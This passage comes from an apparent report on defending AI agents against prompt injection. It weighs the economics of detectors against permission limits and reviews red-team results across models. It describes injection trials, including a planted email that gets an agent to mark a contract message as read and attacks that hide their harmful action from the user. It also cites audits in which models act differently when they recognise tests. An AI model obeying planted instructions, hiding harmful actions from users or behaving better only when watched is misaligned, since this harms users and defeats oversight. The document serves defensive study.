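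Detector alarms also alert the company to persistent attackers. At a miss rate of 1 percent, an attacker sets off 99 alarms on average before getting through. If the company blocks the sender after five attempts, the chance of success falls from 63 percent over 100 attempts to about 5 percent, at least until the attacker finds another address. A limit on payments gives no such warning unless somebody reads the log of refused payments. But the alarms are useful only if people take them seriously, which is hard when most are false.

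### Detectors that fail together

A second detector looks like a cheap way to lower the miss rate. If two detectors each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1 percent of attacks get past both. If the failures are correlated, the joint miss rate is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where m is the miss rate of each detector and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both detectors always miss the same attacks. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint miss rate is 1 percent plus 4.5 percent, or 5.5 percent. The second detector then catches fewer than half of the attacks that the first one missed, when the company may have expected it to catch nine in ten.

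The attacker also has some control over the correlation between the scanners' failures. Two scanners might fail on different messages in a fixed test collection but both fail on a message that someone has rewritten until it passed each of them. Touzet and colleagues report that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect such dependence between probabilities.

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) proposes scoring each layer of an agent's security between 0 and 1, and multiplying the scores only if the layers fail roughly independently. The more conservative alternative is to give the whole system the score of its weakest layer. Both methods treat every layer as necessary, so neither suits a second scanner that backs up the first. Raftari's warning about layers that depend on the same service or credential applies to any combination of layers, including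 limits on the agent's actions. For example, an approved list of recipients and a payment cap are both useless if the agent can obtain an administrator's password.

A moderately effective limit can reduce losses more than a second detector that tends to miss the same attacks as the first. Suppose the company keeps one detector that misses 10 percent of attacks and adds a limit that removes 80 percent of the damage from those. The remaining loss is 2 percent of the loss with no safeguards, compared with 5.5 percent for the two detectors. Even a limit that removed half the damage would do slightly better than the second detector, leaving 5 percent, provided the attack that evaded the detector couldn't also defeat the limit.

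### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of an agent's tool calls are harmless, so even an accurate detector's alarms are mostly false. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 90 percent of hostile calls with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. A million calls then include 100 hostile ones and 999,900 harmless ones. The detector catches 90 of the hostile calls and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 112 is right. If a person takes two minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes 336 hours, or nearly four hours for every attack found.

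Catching more attacks barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100 hostile calls, only 1 alarm in 101 would be correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would make nearly half of the alarms correct. For a team that checks alarms by hand, the false alarm rate therefore probably deserves attention first.

The company can also tighten permissions so that the detector has fewer calls to check. Suppose that only 1 call in 100 could then do serious harm, and that all the hostile calls are among these. The detector now checks 10,000 calls instead of a million. With the same accuracy, it catches the same 90 attacks but raises only 99 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms are correct.

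### When to block a call

A detector usually produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the application blocks the call. The likelihood ratio is the useful quantity here. It says how much more often a given score occurs among hostile calls than among harmless ones. If p is the share of calls that are hostile, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the call is hostile = p / (1 − p) × likelihood ratio

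Let C be the cost of blocking a harmless call and D the damage from allowing a hostile one. Blocking is worthwhile when the odds multiplied by D exceed C. Rearranging this, the application should block when

likelihood ratio > C(1 − p) / (pD)

Suppose again that 1 call in 10,000 is hostile, and that a false block costs $5 of somebody's time. The threshold depends heavily on the damage:

| Damage from a hostile call | Block when the likelihood ratio exceeds |
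|---|---|
| $500 | 100 |
| $50,000 | 1 |
| $5 million | 0.01 |

If an attack would cause $50,000 in damage, the application should block any call that looks even slightly more like an attack than like ordinary work, which could mean blocking a large share of ordinary work. If a limit reduced the damage to $500, the application could block only when the evidence favored an attack by 100 to 1. Limits therefore make a less intrusive detector reasonable, and the reduction in false blocks offsets some of the annoyance the limits cause users.

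For the detector that catches 90 percent of attacks with a 1 percent false alarm rate, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90, because a hostile call is 90 times as likely to trigger it as a harmless one. Blocking flagged calls is therefore worthwhile once the damage exceeds about $560, even though 111 alarms in 112 are false. The absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, because the detector stays silent on 10 percent of hostile calls and 99 percent of harmless ones. Above about $495,000 of damage, the remaining risk is too high, and the application should block the call even without an alarm. Since it would then block every call, the company might as well remove the tool, which needs no detector. A detector of this quality affects the decision only when the damage lies between those two figures.

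The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of p, and an attacker can change the true value overnight. If hostile calls are ten times as common as the company thinks, its threshold is about ten times too high. The harm from a false block is also easy to underestimate, since frustrated users may move their work to an unmonitored tool.

### Rare, very large losses

An average damage of $50,000 per successful attack can come from very different patterns of loss. Suppose that 99 successful attacks in 100 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $4.01 million. The average is still $50,000, and 20 successes a year still give an expected loss of $1 million. A limit that stops any single incident from costing more than $100,000 reduces the average to $10,900, a saving of 78 percent, without affecting 99 incidents in 100. Halving the miss rate instead saves 50 percent and leaves about a 10 percent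 chance of a $4.01 million loss each year.

A company would probably misjudge this pattern from its own experience. With 20 successes a year, the very large loss occurs in fewer than one year in five. In the other years, recorded losses average $10,000, and a strict limit seems too expensive for such a small problem. Touzet and colleagues cite heavy tails and sparse data among the reasons to keep updating AI risk models as new incidents and test results arrive.

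### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists have studied a similar choice since 1972, when Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. In *Secure or Insure?* (2008), Grossklags, Christin and Chuang classify a firewall as self-protection and backups as self-insurance, and note that disconnecting a computer from the network does both. The distinction is closer to the two sides of the bow-tie than to the difference between detecting and limiting. For instance, keeping outside mail away from an assistant is self-protection, although it detects nothing.

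Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, writes out Ehrlich and Becker's standard model of self-protection. The decision-maker chooses how much to spend, e, to maximise

p(e) × u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e)

where w is wealth, ℓ is the possible loss, p(e) is its probability, and u measures how much the decision-maker values each outcome. The first term is the case where the loss happens despite the spending. The decision-maker has paid for the protection and suffers the full loss as well.

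This leads to a result that surprised economists. One would expect cautious people to want more of anything that reduces risk, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that this holds for self-insurance and not necessarily for self-protection. Suppose a small company has $1 million and faces a 20 percent chance of losing $800,000. It can spend $50,000 either on a detector that halves the probability or on a limit that halves the loss. Both reduce the expected loss by $80,000, and a company that cares only about averages would be indifferent. These are the outcomes:

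| Choice | If the loss happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% chance of being left with $200,000 | $1 million |
| Detector | 10% chance of being left with $150,000 | $950,000 |
| Limit | 20% chance of being left with $550,000 | $950,000 |

The detector makes the worst outcome less likely but slightly more severe. Where the limit leaves a loss of $400,000, the detector leaves an even chance of losing $800,000 or nothing, so anybody who dislikes risk would choose the limit. The case for the limit is even stronger if losing $800,000 would close the company.

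In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter (2016) modeled people who can also save. They found that more risk-averse people always choose more self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss. They choose more self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss, only if that probability is already small enough. A cautious company facing rare attacks may therefore want more of both.

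When losses are rare, an ordinary insurance policy can also be better value than limits. As Grossklags and colleagues summarise Ehrlich and Becker, the price of self-insurance doesn't depend on how likely the loss is. A restriction on an assistant gets in the way every working day even if no attack ever comes, whereas a premium should be lower for a rarer loss. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, restates Ehrlich and Becker's further findings from 1972 that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but can complement self-protection. A company with a policy might then relax its limits and keep its detectors, especially if the insurer charges less for a lower risk. That makes sense for stolen money, but insurance is a weaker substitute for limits on data because it can't make a leaked payroll file private again.

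### Choosing one safeguard or both

Grossklags and colleagues put both kinds of safeguard into one formula. For a single company, it amounts to minimising

pL(1 − s)(1 − e) + be + cs

Here pL is the expected loss with no safeguards, e is the level of protection and s is the level of self-insurance, each between 0 and 1. Full protection costs b and full self-insurance costs c. Because every cost is linear, the cheapest choice is always full protection alone, full self-insurance alone, or neither. Buying both in full is never best, since either one removes the whole loss.

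That result seems to count against combining detectors with limits, but it depends on protection that can be perfect. Suppose the expected loss is $1 million, full detection would cost $100,000 and full limits $150,000. The company should buy only detection. Now suppose that neither can remove more than 80 percent of the loss, and that 80 percent of each costs 80 percent of the price. The total costs, including the remaining loss, become:

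| Choice | Safeguards | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | $80,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 |
| Limits only | $120,000 | $200,000 | $320,000 |
| Both | $200,000 | $40,000 | $240,000 |

Using the detector and the limits together now costs the least. They are worth combining because each is imperfect. If the detector could remove 95 percent of the loss at the same rate, the limits would cost more than they save.

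The same article considers networks in which everyone's protection depends on the least careful member. Suppose 50 teams in a company run assistants that read one another's mail, and each team has a 5 percent chance of neglecting its scanner. The chance that at least one team neglects its scanner is 92 percent. Grossklags and colleagues found that even a small suspicion of neglect can lead everyone in such a network to give up on protection and insure themselves. A team's payment cap works whether or not the other 49 teams maintain their scanners, and in a large organisation this independence could matter more than any difference in price.

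### How much to spend in total

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting one set of information. They call the probability that an attack succeeds without further spending the vulnerability, v. L is the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

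[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The best amount to spend is the one at which the last dollar reduces the expected loss by a dollar. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, this amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss.

In one of their examples, L is $400,000 and an attack is certain to succeed if the company does nothing. Spending $100,000 halves that probability, which saves $200,000. Spending another $100,000 would lower it only to one third, saving about $67,000 more, so the company should stop at $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss.

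In the second family, very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. Using similar figures, Gordon and Loeb found that spending is worthwhile only if vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 percent. Below that range there is little to gain, and above it the money achieves too little. An agent that reads outside text all day and faces adaptive attackers may well belong near the top of the range. The model treats the damage, L, as fixed, so it can't be used to decide whether to spend on limits instead. But limits would lower L, which would also reduce how much is worth spending on detection.

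The 37 percent figure has become a rule of thumb, but it assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes, makes one decision at one moment, and faces a single threat whose probability it can't influence. It also assumes that protection improves smoothly with spending, with no fixed cost, and that no loss is catastrophic. Several of these assumptions fit agents badly. For example, a sandbox costs a good deal to set up before it protects anything.

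Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that even within the model, the best amount to spend can exceed 37 percent of the expected loss. It can approach 50 percent under the original conditions, and 100 percent without a technical requirement about the smoothness of S. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites later proofs that the 37 percent limit holds whenever S is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

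Willemson's counterexamples assume that a company can remove a threat completely by spending enough money, for example by closing an attack route. This suggests that the 37 percent rule applies better to scanners, where each improvement tends to help less than the last, than to rebuilding an assistant so that data from outside emails can never reach the payment tool.

### Where detection or limits come first

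Detection is the better investment when restrictions would cost more than the losses they prevent. Suppose the company's assistants handle 500,000 tasks a year, and a list of approved recipients blocks 5 percent of those tasks. If each blocked task takes $30 of staff time, the list costs $750,000 a year, which is more than the $625,000 that halving all damage would save. If the list blocked only 1 percent, it would cost $150,000 and be well worth having. The list would probably cost too much for a sales team that writes to strangers all day but be worthwhile for a payroll team.

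For some tasks, restricting permissions also can't usefully limit the damage. An assistant that sends draft contracts to new business partners needs access to the contracts and permission to write to new addresses. Narrowing either would stop it from doing its job, and nobody can recall a contract once a stranger has read it. The company therefore has to rely on a person or a classifier to recognise the wrong recipient. There is also a strong case for using a scanner that the company already pays for and can apply to every assistant at little extra cost, even if its miss rate is mediocre.

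For a payment tool, limits should come before detection. A thief can try many invoices, one large transfer can lose more than a year of small ones, and a misread decimal point can do as much harm as fraud. A daily cap set a little above normal spending blocks very few legitimate payments. File deletion is similar, since keeping deleted files for 30 days takes some storage but hardly interferes with work.

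Most assistants have tools of both sorts, so a single ratio of detection to limits for a whole company makes little sense. The calculation works better when done separately for each line of the bow-tie diagram, with the scanner's cost divided among the lines it protects.

### Attackers respond to a smaller prize

All the formulas so far take the number of attacks as given. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, argue that such formulas are incomplete because hackers change their strategies in response to a company's spending.

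Suppose each attempt takes $200 of an attacker's time, succeeds 2 percent of the time, and brings in $20,000 when it works. The expected return is $400 per attempt, so the attacker carries on. If a payment cap reduces the prize to $8,000, the expected return falls to $160, which is less than the attempt costs, and the attacker stops. The cap therefore prevents all of the company's losses from these attacks, not just 60 percent of them.

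A better detector could deter the attacker too, since a success rate of 0.8 percent with the original prize also gives $160. But the attacker may be able to restore the success rate by rewriting the message, which won't raise the cap. Willemson mentions that security spending can make attacks more expensive, but doesn't specify how an attacker's costs depend on a defender's spending.

Deterrence works best against attacks that take skilled effort. If software sends the messages for a cent each and 2 percent succeed, any prize above 50 cents makes the attack worthwhile, and no practical cap is that low. Limits can also reduce the company's loss without reducing the attacker's gain. Being able to recover files spoils an extortion attempt, for example, but doesn't make a stolen copy less valuable to a competitor.

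Attackers who give up on one target may choose another. In one of Grossklags and colleagues' games, the attacker always hits only the least protected member of a group. The group's total cost is lowest when it deliberately leaves one member exposed, with good self-insurance if the price is reasonable, while the others protect themselves slightly more. Grossklags and colleagues note that the exposed member could be a honeypot, a decoy system built to attract attacks and lose little when they succeed. A company could set up an assistant with a fake payroll folder and no real powers. Since no employee would have a reason to use it, almost any alert about an attempt to access the folder would be genuine.

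## Experiments on recognising and resisting hostile input

The examples in the last section assumed that 1, 2 or 10 percent of attacks get past an agent's detectors. Measured rates run from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model, the task and how many attempts the attacker gets. A company that wants to use one of these figures in a budget needs to know how researchers measured it.

### Scanners and trained models

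Input scanners and models trained to ignore planted instructions are both meant to recognise hostile text. Anthropic uses scanners called probes in most of its agent products. Like the probes of Ye and colleagues, they read the model's internal activations, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the report on testing that Anthropic published with the model).

Developers then have to choose what the application does with a flagged message. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards the whole email. That stops the attack, but the user also loses any legitimate information in it.

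He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the usual procedure for training the agent's own model. The developer runs an automated attacker against the model, keeps the attacks that work and retrains the model on them. In one form of retraining, the model learns to imitate the steps it took on the same task when no attack was present. In another, reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task under attack and receives a score:

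reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the model finishes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Otherwise each is 0. The model earns the reward only if it finishes the user's task and ignores the attack. An agent that resists the attack but then gives up on the task scores zero, the same as one that sends the payroll file to a stranger. He and colleagues suggest that this crude score may be one reason why retrained agents often get worse at ordinary work.

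### How a trial works

Each trial combines an ordinary task, a place where an attacker could plausibly write, and a harmful action the attacker wants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. A program then checks whether the agent made the tool call to mark that message as read.

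Researchers can count successful attacks per attempt or per scenario, and the two measures can give very different impressions. Anthropic reports that about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded in a desktop test of Claude Opus 5. All the successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 1 attempt in 13 succeeded.

Careful studies also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent finishes, both with and without an attack present. Neither count means much without this measure, because an agent that ignores every email is very hard to hijack but can't do tasks that depend on email.

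Test results also depend on how freely the attacker can adapt. A fixed test replays prepared attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker revise the attack after each attempt, sometimes hundreds of times. In a 2025 study by Nasr and others, cited by Dziemian and colleagues, adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences, including some with a reported attack success rate of 0 percent.

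### The fall across model generations

The best argument for investing in detection is that models have improved quickly. Anthropic has run the same three tests on successive Claude models, and the table shows the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded. The models had no scanners and used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Test | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
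|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 12.71% | 0.31% | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Desktop | 12.0% | 2.25% | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.54% |
| Browser | 50.7% | 0.93% | 40.0% | 31.5% | 3.70% |

From Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, the rate fell by a factor of about 40 in coding and more than 50 in the browser. Few restrictions on an agent's permissions could reduce expected losses that much without interfering with its work.

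A separate benchmark, IPI, allows some comparison between companies' models. The security firm Gray Swan built it with government institutes and several AI developers, and it contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 percent with 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent with 15 attempts for Opus 4.8. The 15-attempt rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 was 2.8 percent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate was 16.5 percent for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly below its predecessor's 20.8 percent. These results call for some caution because Anthropic published them, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public.

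Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, thinks prompt injection is impossible to solve in general but says blocking has become much better in specific cases. The figures also go out of date quickly, as Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes that model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give a number.

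Progress hasn't been steady, though. Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 in the coding and desktop tests. The browser results of Anthropic's most capable line also got worse, from 5.9 percent for Mythos Preview to 29.7 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic defends Opus 4.8 as a better compromise because it mistakes harmless content for an attack less often, and so disrupts less legitimate work. A trained model therefore has something like a detector's threshold, and a developer can lower the attack success rate by making the model more suspicious of everything. If the false alarm rate isn't reported too, readers can't tell whether a falling attack success rate reflects better judgement or just more suspicion.

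### Ten attempts and a hundred

On ART, an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. These figures can't be compared with Opus 5's to measure progress, because the benchmarks use different attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 explains that ART also covers direct injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its own safety rules.

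The figures are more useful for checking the formula for repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 38 percent of the time in ten attempts and 99 percent of the time in a hundred. The prediction for ten attempts is close to the reported figure, but the one for a hundred is far too high.

The likeliest explanation is that an average of 4.7 percent hides large differences between scenarios. Suppose that attacks never work in 37 percent of scenarios and work 7.5 percent of the time in the rest. The success rates would then be:

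- after 1 attempt, 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%
- after 10 attempts, 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10), or 34%
- after 100 attempts, 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^100), or 63%

This simple split matches all three measured figures to within about half a percentage point. The real pattern is surely messier, and other mixtures would fit too. Attacks on the same weakness also tend to fail together, which would flatten the curve similarly.

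If the split is roughly right, 63 percent is a poor guide to any particular agent. An agent whose tasks resemble the vulnerable scenarios will almost certainly be compromised within a hundred attempts, while one whose tasks resemble the resistant scenarios may not be. The rate may also rise above 63 percent with more attempts. If attacks in the resistant scenarios worked 0.1 percent of the time instead of never, the figures for up to a hundred attempts would look much the same, but a thousand attempts would succeed in nearly two thirds of those scenarios.

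Newer models show the same clustering. Single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 38 percent, but Gray Swan measured 20.0 percent. In the browser test, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Within those 11, more than 40 percent of attempts succeeded. Only a quarter as many attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, but they were spread across 9 scenarios, so the two models are about equally easy to beat for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

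### What scanners add

Anthropic's tests also show how much a scanner helps once the model has done what it can. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on:

| Test | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8, desktop | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 0.25% |

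In coding, the probes stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded against either Opus model. On the desktop, they stopped only 28 percent of those that would have succeeded against Opus 4.8. The probes may be less accurate on screenshots, or they may miss the same attacks as the model, which would be unsurprising because they read the model's own activations.

The probes made no clear difference against a persistent attacker on the desktop, who could fail a few more of the 200 attempts allowed per scenario and still succeed. The attacker broke 7 of 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 without probes and 8 with them. Anthropic attributes the extra one to a single lucky attempt.

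The browser results are far better. Anthropic's deployed safeguards cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 from 31.5 percent to 0.5 percent, and the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 62.8 percent to 3.9 percent. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested a stronger combination of safeguards called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. With it, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Without auto mode or probes, attacks succeeded in 11 of them, so the zero success rate reflects the safeguards as well as the model.

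Zero failures in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent of scenarios, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, but they are not. The earlier system card reports identical results for Opus 4.8 on what appears to be the same set, and says that professional attackers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. The result is therefore strong evidence that auto mode stops attacks that worked on an older model, but weaker evidence about an attacker who practises on Opus 5 with auto mode switched on.

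These tables also cover only attacks. They don't show how often the probes flag harmless web pages, so a company can't tell from them how much work the protection would interrupt.

### Coding, browsers and desktops

An agent that resists attacks well in one kind of environment can be easy to hijack in another. In a coding test of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat. In a desktop test, where the model works through screenshots and mouse clicks, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Mythos 5 was weakest in the browser, where 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.82 percent on the desktop and 0.45 percent in coding.

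Some of this variation comes from differences between the tests. Each of Anthropic's tests has its own attacker and scenarios, and the browser test allows 10 attempts per scenario instead of 200. Dziemian and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because people attacked all three kinds of agent under the same rules. Attacks succeeded 4.8 percent of the time against agents with ordinary software tools, such as email or shopping, 3.1 percent against desktop agents, and 2.5 percent against coding agents. The coding scenarios used transcripts from real coding sessions, and the researchers suggest that these may have resembled the models' safety training more closely.

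Even that order doesn't hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was weaker on the desktop (1.1 percent) than with ordinary tools (0.6 percent), and so was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2 percent against 8.9 percent). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for direct injection but higher ones when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The coding figure may therefore not apply once a company gives its coding agent a browser.

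### The public competition

Dziemian and colleagues took their figures from a three-week public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most models, successes continued at a fairly constant rate, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

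Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, despite its low attack success rate. The scoring also lowers that rate, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. For Opus 4.5, only 24 percent of the attempts that triggered the harmful action also met the second condition, which implies that the model took the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts, four times the headline rate. Concealment matters because a user who notices an attack can respond to it, but noticing does not undo harm such as the leak of a payroll file.

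The choice of denominator has a similar effect. Participants could try as many drafts as they liked before submitting one for judging, and every draft counted as an attempt. Successes made up 3 percent of attempts but 13 percent of submissions. The 3 percent figure describes an attacker who cannot test drafts beforehand. The 13 percent figure is closer to the success rate of an attacker who can test them on a copy of the agent and send only the most promising one.

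Participants in the competition could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which made their task easier than a real attack. But they had only one turn, so it was harder in that they couldn't build up an attack over several exchanges. Most of the models also ran without extended thinking.

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A fixed test made up of attacks that worked on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost immune, even if a handful of better attacks would get through.

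The reruns also showed that the attacks' original success owed a good deal to luck, since an attack often failed the second time even against the model it had originally beaten. They also provide some evidence of progress outside Anthropic. The attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro, though the newer model had an advantage because nobody had developed any of the attacks against it.

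One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models from several companies. A scanner could learn to recognise that family fairly easily. But the attacks' success suggests that models from different companies share weaknesses, so a scanner and an agent bought from different suppliers may be less independent than the buyer expects.

### Training on more attacks

If training on attacks makes a model more resistant, training on more of them ought to help further. He and colleagues tested this assumption in November 2026. They ran two published attack tools against the same small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a tool called PISmith beat the model on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer managed 33 percent and 4,282 attacks. He and colleagues then retrained models on each collection and exposed them to three kinds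 of attack that they had not met in training, two of them adaptive. The table gives the number of test tasks, out of 40, that each model lost to the most successful of the three:

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

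The agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was the more vulnerable one in three of the four comparisons. He et al. favour repetition as the explanation. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it is likely to reuse it in new words, so thousands of attacks may teach the model to resist only a few tricks. They scored how well each collection accounted for the methods in a set of unseen attacks, and for both tools the score stopped improving early on.

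Three of the four differences amount to only one or two tasks, and the evidence that more attacks can do harm comes mainly from the first row. The second row points slightly the other way. For Llama-8B the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks against 1,671), so those rows are weak evidence about the effect of quantity. The experiment also did not show that trained agents were easier to hijack than untrained ones. As Zorz notes, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already beaten an untrained Qwen3-4B on them, so losing 19 was probably still an improvement. The safer reading is that the number of attacks a vendor trained on is not a measure of protection.

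Retraining also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, Llama-8B originally finished 40 percent of them. After imitation training it finished only about 16 percent, so its low losses in the table are partly due to the agent doing much less overall. Reinforcement learning left it at 26 to 30 percent. Qwen3-4B declined less, from 62 percent to between 49 and 61 percent.

PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, rewards the attack tool for finding new kinds of attack instead of rewording old ones, and corrects the agent at each step instead of giving it a single score. Adaptive attackers beat the resulting agents on at most 10 percent of the same 40 tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B also finished 65 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 62 percent for the original. All of these models are very small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the attacks used in large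 developers' training are similarly repetitive.

### From a test to a deployed agent

A fixed test is easy to run and repeat, so it is useful for checking that a new version of an agent hasn't become vulnerable to old attacks. A bad score proves that the agent is vulnerable, because anyone could reuse the attacks that worked, but a good score is little evidence that it would resist attacks outside the collection.

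An adaptive test better represents the attacker a company should worry about, but its result depends as much on the attacker's skill as on the agent's. Gray Swan's automated attacker at first found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version on older Claude models, and it succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 57.5 percent of the coding scenarios within 200 attempts, which showed that the earlier result had reflected the attacker's limits. The stronger version still had no success against Mythos Preview with extended thinking, but that result alone doesn't show whether the model is exceptionally resistant or the attacker needs further training.

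For Opus 5, the coding attacker had also trained on older models. Anthropic runs bug bounties in which skilled people attack the newest model directly for prizes, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic published the model's results. A company reading a system card should check which model the attackers trained on before comparing rates.

These tests overstate the danger in some ways, because real attackers seldom know an agent's exact instructions and tools, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise their risk of being caught. But the tests also understate it, because a real attacker can wait for months, combine several documents or choose a task that no tester thought of. Results also depend on settings such as extended thinking. Turning it off raised the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding from 7 to 17 percent, so a company that does this to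 save money can't rely on the lower figure.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that this awareness affected a choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. Those audits covered general conduct, not prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. But a planted instruction in an artificial inbox is a fairly obvious sign of a test, and a model that becomes more careful when it notices it is being tested would do better in these experiments than in real use.

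For the email assistant, a sensible budget would use different figures for different attackers. Sending the same hostile message to a million inboxes is much like running a fixed test, so the success rate per attempt is a reasonable guide. Someone who wants this company's payroll file will keep trying, so the share of scenarios lost after many adaptive attempts is the better figure. In the coding test of Opus 5 with extended thinking, the success rate per attempt was 0.56 percent and the share of scenarios lost was 33 percent. With probes switched on, these fell to 0.18 percent and 10 percent.

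## Experiments on restricting permissions and data flows

Permission systems are built on the assumption that some attacks will manipulate the model, so they use ordinary code outside the model to decide which tool calls may run. A malicious email can change what the model requests, but the code still applies the same rules to each request.

### Ideas from the 1970s

Narisetty and colleagues trace these systems to four older ideas in computer security. One is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 and which underlies permission scoping. Another is the reference monitor, which Anderson described in 1972. This component must check every access against a policy, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. A second language model acting as judge would be too large to verify.

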